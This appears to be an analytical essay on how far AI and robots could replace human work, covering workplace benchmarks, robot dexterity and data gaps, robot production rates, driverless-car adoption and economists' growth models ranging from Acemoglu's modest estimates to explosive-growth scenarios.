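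Most tests also supply context that a worker would have to find. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code from real companies, with their own rules on matters such as billing and tax. The best system, built on Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts. This suggests that AI struggles with unfamiliar code, but the score is imprecise because the benchmark has only ten tasks, and one unusually hard task can move it by ten points. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot. They found that, apart from built-in limits such as the inability to do physical work, the main obstacles to saving more time were privacy rules and companies' private systems. A better model alone would not remove those obstacles.

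Longer tests are beginning to appear. ORGWorld puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Completing nearly 70% of whole workdays is impressive, but an employee who failed three days in ten would still need close supervision. Scores for people doing the same simulated work would make the test more informative.

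Tests should also account for cost, because a machine that costs ten times a worker's wage won't replace many workers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe that many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. They therefore built their own test from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, where they expect the best models to matter most. This is a sensible way to track the most valuable uses of AI, but a high score would not show that AI can replace the average worker. Models are also getting faster. In OpenAI's simulations of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

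The fairest test might be a trial period. An employer could give an AI and several newly hired people the same job for six months, with the same accounts, colleagues and feedback. Managers would judge the finished work without knowing who had done it, and the employer would count all its costs, including wages, computing, supervision and mistakes. To support a claim about AGI, the testers would have to run the trial on a random sample of mainly non-physical jobs and state the passing mark in advance. For a forecast about jobs, a reasonable mark would be matching the median new employee at no greater cost. Rare, serious errors would need a separate count, since an AI could match people's average work and still be unfit for a job in which one mistake can bankrupt a client.

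## Evidence on robots and physical work

Even a fair trial of AI in office jobs would leave out the billions of people who do physical work for a living. AI can now prove theorems that most mathematicians could not, but when Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robotics in *Where Autonomy Works*, no general-purpose robot had cooked pasta or cleaned a whole kitchen.

Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s. Tasks that people find hard, such as complex calculation, can be easy for a computer, while tasks they find trivial, such as moving objects, can be very hard. Moravec argued that people don't notice how difficult perception and movement are because these skills evolved over hundreds of millions of years, far longer than abstract reasoning. The paradox is a summary of past experience, not a law of nature, so the specific obstacles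 behind it are better evidence about what robots will be able to do.

### What makes physical work different

One obstacle is touch. The human hand has 17,000 receptors for light touch (Fortune, 2025), and robot hands have nothing close to that. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. He says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

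Mistakes also have worse consequences in the physical world. An AI looking for a proof can make 100 attempts and keep the one that passes the check, but a robot carrying a full glass has only one attempt. Robots therefore have to be very reliable. A robot that handles 1,000 items a day makes ten mistakes if it succeeds 99% of the time, and one if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. Some mistakes are also dangerous. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot (Edwards, 2025, *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*).

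Hardware is also expensive. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) gives average selling prices for humanoids of up to $200,000 in 2024, and lists short battery life as another barrier to using them at home. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks expects prices to fall fourfold at most, because a machine that lifts real loads can't shrink as computer chips did. That looks too pessimistic, since by early 2026 1X was offering its home robot Neo for $20,000, and Chinese manufacturers were selling four-legged robots for less than a tenth of what Boston Dynamics charged. The cheaper machines may be less capable, but price seems a smaller obstacle than dexterity.

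### How robot foundation models learn

Most industrial robots follow a script. An arm in a car factory welds the same joint thousands of times, and engineers have to reprogram it for a different job. A robot foundation model is a neural network that learns from a broad collection of data before its developers adapt it to particular tasks. The best-known type, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. Developers usually train one in three stages:

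1. They start with a model that has already learned from text and images on the internet, so it can recognise a mug and understand "put the mug in the sink".
2. They train it on recordings of robots at work. In many of these a person operates the robot by remote control, and each recording pairs the camera images with the positions of the robot's motors. The model learns to predict the movement that the operator made next.
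3. They fine-tune it on examples of the specific task, often hundreds of repetitions of an activity that lasts 10 to 30 seconds.

Other developers start from models that generate video, or train mainly in simulation. They all expect broad training to work better than training from scratch for each task, and some evidence supports this. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with single-task models in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, and the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

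General language models with no such training were poor at controlling robots until recently. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) asked language models to move a simulated arm step by step through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many models completed none. No model could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The models were also too slow to control a legged robot in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second. They managed fewer than one every two seconds.

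### Rehearsed tasks and unfamiliar homes

A video of a robot folding a shirt is weak evidence unless viewers know how often the robot fails, whether it has practised in that room, and whether a person is controlling it. The results below, all from Rivière and Denain's review, are for robots operating without human control.

| Task | Robot | Success rate | Tested in new places or on new objects? |
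|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in warehouses | Amazon's Vulcan and others | Over 99% | Many kinds of object, but in a space designed for the robot |
| Plugging cables into battery packs | Humanoids at the battery maker CATL | 99%, according to CATL | No |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | DYNA-1 | 99.4% | Not in this run |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | Figure's humanoid | About 95% | No |
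| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence's robot | 95%, but 75% for harder items such as jeans | Yes, in a separate demonstration with 50 new items in a new home |
| Everyday precision tasks, such as using a key | Physical Intelligence's robot | About 52% on average | No |

Robots do best where the work is repetitive and the surroundings stay the same. Unlike a warehouse, a home can't be built around its robots, so the ability to cope with unfamiliar places and objects matters most for household work. Speed matters less because robots, though typically three to ten times slower than people, can work 20 hours a day.

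In September 2026, Figure ran the largest test in unfamiliar homes. Its humanoid, running a new model called Helix 2.5, had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes strict scoring in which the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for example, and a trial failed if a person stepped in for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version of the model with the same design and practice on the same chores, but without the initial training on human behaviour, succeeded in only 9%.

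This is good evidence that a robot can transfer a skill to a new home, but not that it can learn new chores, because Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere. That may be why rival roboticists say the model doesn't really generalise, as 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports. The success rate is also too low for a useful household robot. If each chore independently has a 56% chance of success, the robot completes all three only 18% of the time.

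Remote operation makes other results hard to interpret. Rivière and Denain thought 1X's Neo did not appear to be working by itself in a video of it watering plants. According to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid robots at home*, Neo's owners can schedule remote human supervision for tasks the robot doesn't know. This may be a sensible way to collect training data, but a remotely operated robot still needs a human worker. A better test, proposed in Shimel's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026), is whether customers keep paying for robots to do useful work with no hidden human involved.

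### A sudden acceleration in late 2026

General language models have improved quickly at robotics since the summer of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index and tracks the odds that the best system outscores π0, the leading model of October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. By late November, two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, ranked above every model designed for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

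The five-week figure is a weak basis for a forecast because much of the new trend depends on those two models, which raised the top score by 281 points, a fivefold rise in the odds, within eight days. Both models do better with robots than their coding scores would predict, and Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robotics. If so, part of the jump may be a one-time gain. Playground also sells robot evaluations. Robot benchmarks are expensive to run, and It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams gaming one that relies on volunteers to compare models.

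The best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, mostly because of failed attempts. Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasts another year, the model will complete nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter.

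The model would still be expensive to run if it failed less often. Whether it spends $115 in 30 minutes or $12 in three, it costs more than $200 an hour, many times the wage of most manual workers. Specialised models can cost far less. In *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), Dream Labs offers one from $3 an hour and says it can control robots it has never encountered. The price of general models therefore casts doubt on whether they will control most robots directly, but not on whether robots will become affordable.

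### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from text already on the internet, but there is no similar store of data on how to move a robot's hands. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, matching the vision-language model's training data would take about 100,000 years.

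Goldberg doubts that simulation or online video will soon provide a shortcut to teaching robots to handle objects. Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk or fly but is unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from it.

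The 100,000-year estimate is best read as a measure of the present data shortage, because it assumes that the pace of collection never changes. If companies collect one year of data in the first year and double the amount they collect each year after that, their total will pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. The estimate also assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, but they may need less because they can start from models that already recognise objects and interpret instructions.

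*Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure planned to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. By September 2026, Figure said it was adding about 35 minutes of human activity to its collection every second. At that rate, it would add 2,100 years of data a year and reach 100,000 years in about 48 years, or in about five if the rate doubled annually.

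Brooks objects that this is the wrong kind of data, however much of it there is. A video shows where a hand moves but not how hard it presses or what it feels. Speech recognition succeeded partly because engineers already knew which features of sound listeners rely on, and nobody has comparable knowledge or recordings for touch. Brooks calls the idea that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

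Figure's experiment counts against the strongest version of this objection. Training on records of human behaviour raised the success rate from 9% to 56%, so a robot can learn a lot about handling objects without feeling what a person felt. But handling toys, bedding and towels takes little force or precision. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had already explained that a robot with no sense of touch can fold towels because it can see whether it has a good grip, and because an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter.

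Turning a key is a harder case. Holson called it "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing", yet Physical Intelligence's robot has unlocked a door and a lockbox. The company reports needing under nine hours of task-specific data for most such skills. But the robot was about five times slower than a person and may have worked only with those locks. A more decisive test would use Holson's other challenges, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, in homes and with objects new to the robot.

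Robots already at work are another source of data, which Goldberg favours. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. Goldberg recommends combining machine learning with conventional engineering so that robots are reliable enough to sell now, then using their data to teach them related skills. However, sorting packages teaches a robot little about cooking. General-purpose robots would produce more varied data, but few people will buy them before they are useful. Dream Labs hopes that cheap hardware will help, since a capable pair of robot arms can now cost about $2,000.

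AI might also speed up robotics research. Berman and colleagues gave language models four hours and a graphics processor to train controllers for legged robots, and newer models generally did better than older ones. Automated researchers could find methods that need less data or build more accurate simulators. But they would still have to check those simulators against real objects, and thinking faster wouldn't speed up the physical experiments. A forecast that automated AI research will solve robotics therefore needs an estimate of how many physical trials are required and how long they will take.

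### Self-driving cars from demonstration to deployment

Self-driving cars are the best example of how long a capable robot can take to become common. In 2009, Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

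Driverless cars worked well enough to sell rides long before they had much effect on the ride-hailing market. Waymo had to expand city by city, satisfy regulators and obtain more cars, and remote staff still guide its cars through unfamiliar situations. Growth is now fast, and forecasters disagree mainly about how long it will stay fast. In 2025, the median expert on LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters, predicted that driverless cars would provide 7.3% of ride-hailing trips in 2027. The superforecaster Dan Mayland predicted 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

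Mayland's figures assume that the share doubles every year, while the experts' figure requires it to triple every year until 2027. Mayland thought the experts might have given too little weight to regulation and other physical barriers. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Even so, his forecast for 2030 implies a 64-fold increase in about six years.

Household and factory robots could spread more slowly or more quickly than driverless cars. Dream Labs points out that cars were already useful with a human driver, so millions of people bought them and could supply driving data. A humanoid that can't work by itself has few buyers. Driving is also mostly navigation, in which a few centimetres rarely matter, while handling objects often requires millimetre precision. But dropping a towel is harmless, so companies can sell towel-folding robots long before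 they are as reliable as a driverless car has to be. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for paying clients in three months. The slow spread of driverless cars is therefore a stronger reason to expect delays in surgery and construction than in laundries.

Taking over taxi journeys would also fall far short of transforming the economy. Brooks argues that technologies such as electricity and container shipping needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do that. Those cases are a good reason not to assume instant change, but none of those technologies could help design and build more of itself, as capable robots might.

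### How quickly factories could build robots

Large-scale physical work takes many machines. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly output was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
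| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

Extending the trend for humanoid robots gives about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this figure, because growth is easy from such a small base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, not productive work. The slow growth in robotic arms is a useful comparison, since factories already have established uses for them.

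Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. They looked at wartime production, including that of American fighter planes, whose output growth rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War. They also considered robot factories, which take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

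The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so existing output would support 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. Suppliers can expand, since reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière concluded that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million.

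Those numbers are large for a new industry but small compared with the labour market. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does about 1,825 hours of human work a year, roughly the same as one full-time employee. At 10 million robots a year, it would take a century to build a billion. A professional forecaster makes the same point in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, arguing that removing 7 million American labouring and moving jobs would take a lot of robots. Simpler machines would do some of the work, but for robots to transform the economy within a few years of the first capable ones, production would have to grow much faster than this.

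### If robots helped build robots

Robots could speed up production by supplying the labour for it. Suppose making one robot takes 800 hours of human work, including mining, making parts and building factories. At $25 an hour, that work would cost $20,000. A robot that does 1,825 hours of human work a year could make about 2.3 more robots a year. If each new robot started making robots at once, the number of robots would double in under four months.

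New robots can't start at once, however, because factories take time to build. If p is the number of robots that each robot's labour produces in a year, and T is the delay in years before that labour results in working robots, the steady growth rate g satisfies:

g = p × e^(−gT)

With p at 2.3, the number of robots doubles about every eight months if the delay is nine months, and about every 13 months if the delay is two years. Going from 10 million robots to a billion takes 6.6 doublings, or about four and a half years with the shorter delay and seven with the longer one. Faster or more capable robots would raise p, but the delay limits how much this speeds up growth. With the two-year delay, doubling p shortens the doubling time only from 13 months to about ten.

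The calculation also assumes that robots can do all the work, and assembly is one of the tasks they do worst. Rivière and Denain found that robots had shown only parts of the skills needed to assemble IKEA furniture, and that none had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case. The 19 forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* expect such robots to be able to build a whole PC by themselves around August 2030.

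If robots did 90% of the work of making new robots, people would still have to supply 80 hours per robot. Making 10 million robots a year would then take 400,000 full-time workers, which is manageable, but making a billion a year would take 40 million. Final assembly is a small part of the work. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers could assemble 10 million humanoids a year, so robots would save more labour by making parts, machine tools and buildings than by assembling robots. Making more robots would also take proportionally more metals, electricity and reducers, and extra labour can't quickly open a mine or connect a power station. AI engineers might redesign the robots to use fewer scarce parts, as some makers already do when they choose simple grippers over dexterous hands. The first few million robots would still come mostly from factories that people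 had built.

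## Economic models of what human-level machines would do to growth

Economists' models of AI and robots predict very different growth rates. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work machines can do and how much output depends on the work they can't do.

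### Adding up the savings

The simplest method relies on Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and new software cuts its cost by a quarter, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI. An early draft's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu limits AI's reach to 5% of output. This implies an average saving of about 14% on that output, since 14% of 5% is 0.7%.

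Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn and where success is easy to measure. Diagnosing a patient or teaching a class depends much more on context, and often there is no objective measure of success for an AI to learn from.

The theorem can also give large estimates. If AI affected half the economy and halved the cost of that half, the same calculation would give a gain of 25% over ten years, or 2.3% a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026) mention in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate.

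AI Frontiers contrasts Acemoglu's estimate with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which growth reaches 18% a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But that figure compares ten years of Acemoglu's gains with one year of Korinek's growth, and the difference per year is more than 200-fold.

The forecasts differ this much mainly because they assume different levels of AI capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume AGI. Sceptics who use Acemoglu's figure as a forecast of what human-level AI would do are therefore misreading it. Its inputs also look dated, because by early 2026 graders preferred AI's work to a professional's on most GDPval tasks, few of which have a single right answer.

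### When some tasks stay scarce

Hulten's theorem works well only for small changes. Once a task costs almost nothing, making it cheaper still saves almost nothing, and output depends on the tasks that remain expensive. Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the extreme case in which some tasks become free and unlimited while everything else stays the same:

output multiplier = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

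Here s is the share of today's costs that goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. At zero, it can't, just as a bus company can't replace missing drivers with extra buses. At one or above, an unlimited supply of any one task would make output infinite.

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the multiplier is 1/(1 − s). In the same way, a driver can make twice as many deliveries if the time each one takes is cut by half, and ten times as many if it is cut by nine tenths. The table shows how much the result depends on σ.

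| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The first two rows are examples from Jones and Tonetti, who prefer a σ of 0.3, so on their figures unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy less than 20% larger.

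Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low σ comes partly from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which give values of about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks. They also cite the history of computers. Chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen.

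Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), says that the computers on people's desks now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best early-1970s computers, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. This is good evidence that adding more of the same kind of computing runs into bottlenecks, but weaker evidence about a machine that can also choose the matrix, because that machine would remove the bottleneck.

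The figures in the table also assume that displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If AI did all cognitive work and the displaced half of the workforce did the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them, the gain in output with σ at 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. That would be a large improvement in living standards, but spread over 20 years, it would add only about two percentage points a year to growth.

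If labour were the only other input and all displaced workers moved, the exponent in the formula would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). Automating 75% of the work would then multiply output by about 7 when σ is 0.3, and by 16 when it is 0.5. Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, debated this kind of case in *The Great Inflection* in 2023. Besiroglu claimed that output could rise 10-fold to 100-fold even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. By the formula, that requires a σ between 0.4 and 0.7, which is within the published range but above Jones and Tonetti's value.

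How long the change takes matters just as much. A 16-fold rise in output means growth of 15% a year if it takes 20 years, but less than 3% if it takes a century.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

To estimate how long machines might take to transform the economy, Jones and Tonetti first looked at the past. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, their total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

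The simulations then project this process forward as a feedback loop. Part of each year's output pays for research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and output rises. Jones and Tonetti simulated the loop at two speeds.

| | Machines improve as in American business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
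| Later growth | 2.5% a year in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long-run result if machines eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but only after 75 years or more | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Long-run result if people must always do some tasks | Growth falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth falls towards 0.5% a year |

These figures come from the March 2026 version, and the estimates have kept changing. In the slower case, projected income in 2060 fell from 19% above its old trend in Jones and Tonetti's January version to 13% above it in the March version. In the faster case, projected growth in 2040 rose from just under 10% in the March version to 13% in the slides for a talk by Jones in May.

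In the middle case, where people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never quite gets there, the long-run growth rate is:

growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1% a year, and Φ measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. The formula gives growth of 9% a year when Φ is 0.90 and 19% when Φ is 0.95. If Φ is 1 or above, growth accelerates indefinitely. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for business in general and 2.06 for the computer industry.

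An estimate of 0.95 is too close to 1 to show which side of that threshold the economy is on. Φ depends heavily on how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti put at 1.7% a year. By their approximate formula, a rate of 1.75% would raise Φ to 1. They got the rate by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far businesses had automated each one in past decades. They call this measurement "heroic", and halving the rate nearly eliminates the estimated advantage of machines over people. The finding that growth accelerates slowly is more robust than the long-run result, because income follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether or not growth eventually explodes.

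In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the economist Dominic Coey (2026) considers the model reasonable for explaining the past but unlikely to change an optimist's mind. In the model, research improves machines at every task at once, whereas real companies would direct it at the bottlenecks. The model also has only one kind of idea, so AI can't speed up AI research in particular. And it relies on decades of data, so the past few years have little influence on it.

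Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose number companies can increase by investing, and letting machines help people with bottleneck tasks instead of only replacing them. Adding digital workers may change less than it seems to, because the model already lets a machine replace a person completely at any task it can do. The model doesn't include a machine that suddenly becomes able to do most of the remaining tasks. Coey also concedes that "It takes a model to beat a model", and doesn't supply an alternative model.

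Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes the disagreement to when general-purpose robots will match typical workers. The blogger expects this around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's slower case implies that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later. Once no essential task needs a person, output is limited by factors such as energy rather than by how slowly people improve.

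That logic is sound, but the date looks too early. In the best test of robots in unfamiliar homes as of late 2026, the robots succeeded 56% of the time. Even under optimistic production estimates for 2030, robots would add only as much labour as about 10 million people.

### When machines do all the work

If machines can do every task, including building more machines, output no longer depends on how many people there are. Companies can use the income from their existing machines to buy more, which they can't do with people. This would make growth much faster even without new ideas. New ideas could make growth keep accelerating, because any number of machines can use the same idea at once.

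*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) quantifies the second effect. It uses an estimate that each 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by 0.32%, after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Doubling research effort then raises productivity by 25%. If doubling the machines alone doubles output, doubling both machines and research gives 2.5 times the output, and the growth rate rises by about a quarter each time the economy doubles. Growth still accelerates if doubling the machines alone raises output by only 61%.

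On its own, this feedback would be slow. An economy that started at 3% growth would have to become about a thousand times larger before growth reached 30%. A near-term explosion therefore depends mainly on how quickly companies can multiply AI workers.

For that, Erdil and Besiroglu use a model with no technological progress at all. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

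An AI worker here means enough computing hardware to do an average American worker's job. If software becomes as efficient as the human brain, this hardware would cost about $15,000, by one estimate. The economy would then have to save and invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for Western countries.

Physical work would cost more. If every AI worker also needed a $20,000 robot, the required saving rate would rise to 36%. The model also assumes that the equipment loses much less than 30% of its value each year, which is doubtful for chips that soon become obsolete, and that its price doesn't rise when everyone tries to buy it.

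Many models give similar results. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth jumps from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computers were improving. They also cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models whose results range from a moderate acceleration to output that becomes infinite at a finite date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models all assume that machines can replace people at all or nearly all tasks.

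These researchers are less certain of explosive growth than their models imply. Davidson gave it a 30% chance this century, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu did not make that assumption, and gave about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. In the debate, Besiroglu gave AI that matches human abilities an 80% chance of arriving this century and explosive growth a 65% chance if it does, which makes the chance of both 52%.

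### Energy, regulation and other limits

Besiroglu's opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, gave explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance once AI can do most or all human tasks. The two defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year per person, for at least a decade. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth*, Clancy acknowledges that fairly mainstream growth models imply such growth, but questions whether the models still work so far from the conditions they describe, and whether "a billion little bottlenecks" will slow automation.

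AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* objects that explosive growth would mean consuming enormously more food, energy and housing. O'Neill and colleagues add that such growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because people tend to respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more.

Besiroglu answers that a resource can stop growth only if the economy depends on it, advanced technology can't replace it, and even an enormous effort can't increase its supply tenfold. Nobody in the debate showed that any resource meets all three conditions. But ten years of 30% growth would make the economy 14 times larger, so a tenfold increase in energy might not be enough unless the economy also used energy more efficiently. So resource limits are a better reason to think explosive growth would end soon than to think it could never start.

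**Regulation.** Governments could restrict AI development or use. Erdil and Besiroglu think that holding back development would take lasting cooperation among all major countries, because training keeps getting cheaper. Besiroglu estimated that the cost falls by about 60% a year, which would bring a $500 million training run down to about $50,000 in ten years.

Cheap training would undermine a ban on building AI, but AI would still need a licence to practise medicine or permission to build a power station. Besiroglu accepts that regulation will probably keep AI out of some services, including law and medicine. But Besiroglu also argues that the potential gains would create strong incentives to remove or get round such rules, and finds it hard to be confident either way. Clancy replies that this argument assumes AI is already very powerful. If the rules keep AI from becoming so valuable, there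 will be little pressure to remove them.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Clancy uses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to explain why a century of automation didn't speed up growth. In the model, machines take over 1% of the tasks involved in innovation each year, and the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. But each remaining task also takes 1% more work each year, so the effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%.

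In the same model, for growth to rise tenfold in about 11 years, machines would have to take over a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, leaving people with only 9% of them. Besiroglu considers automation that fast plausible because AI can learn many tasks at once and companies can expand computing power much faster than a workforce. Clancy notes that the computing power used to train AI had already grown 100-million-fold in a decade without visibly affecting economic growth.

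Time could limit growth, since crops have to grow and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to progress. Besiroglu suggests running many experiments at once, designing them better and replacing some with simulations. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year. This seems likely to work better for rockets than for a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear.

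People may still want human teachers, musicians and judges. If such services account for 10% of spending and σ is one half, output would rise only tenfold even if everything else became free. Over ten years, that is 26% a year. With σ at 0.3, output would rise 2.7-fold, or about 10% a year. Both figures would be higher if displaced workers moved into these services. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that people will still strongly prefer other people once machines can do the same work, but there is little evidence either way.

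Clancy's case rests on the combined effect of these obstacles. Each affects only some industries, but the products of industries that escape them become cheap, so those industries shrink as a share of the economy and the slow ones come to dominate it. Besiroglu's best reply is that investors would then have more and more reason to automate the slow industries. Clancy points out that investors have had that reason for a century, and growth still didn't speed up. Clancy has the stronger argument as long as automation proceeds task by task, but it is much weaker against a machine that can learn nearly any job, because no such machine existed during that century.

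### What the models assume

| Model | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI affects about 5% of output and saves about 14% on it | Productivity growth rises by 0.07 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower case | σ is 0.3 and machines improve at their historical pace | Growth reaches 2.5% a year in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster case | σ is 0.3 and all machines improve as fast as computers | Growth reaches about 10% a year in 2040 |
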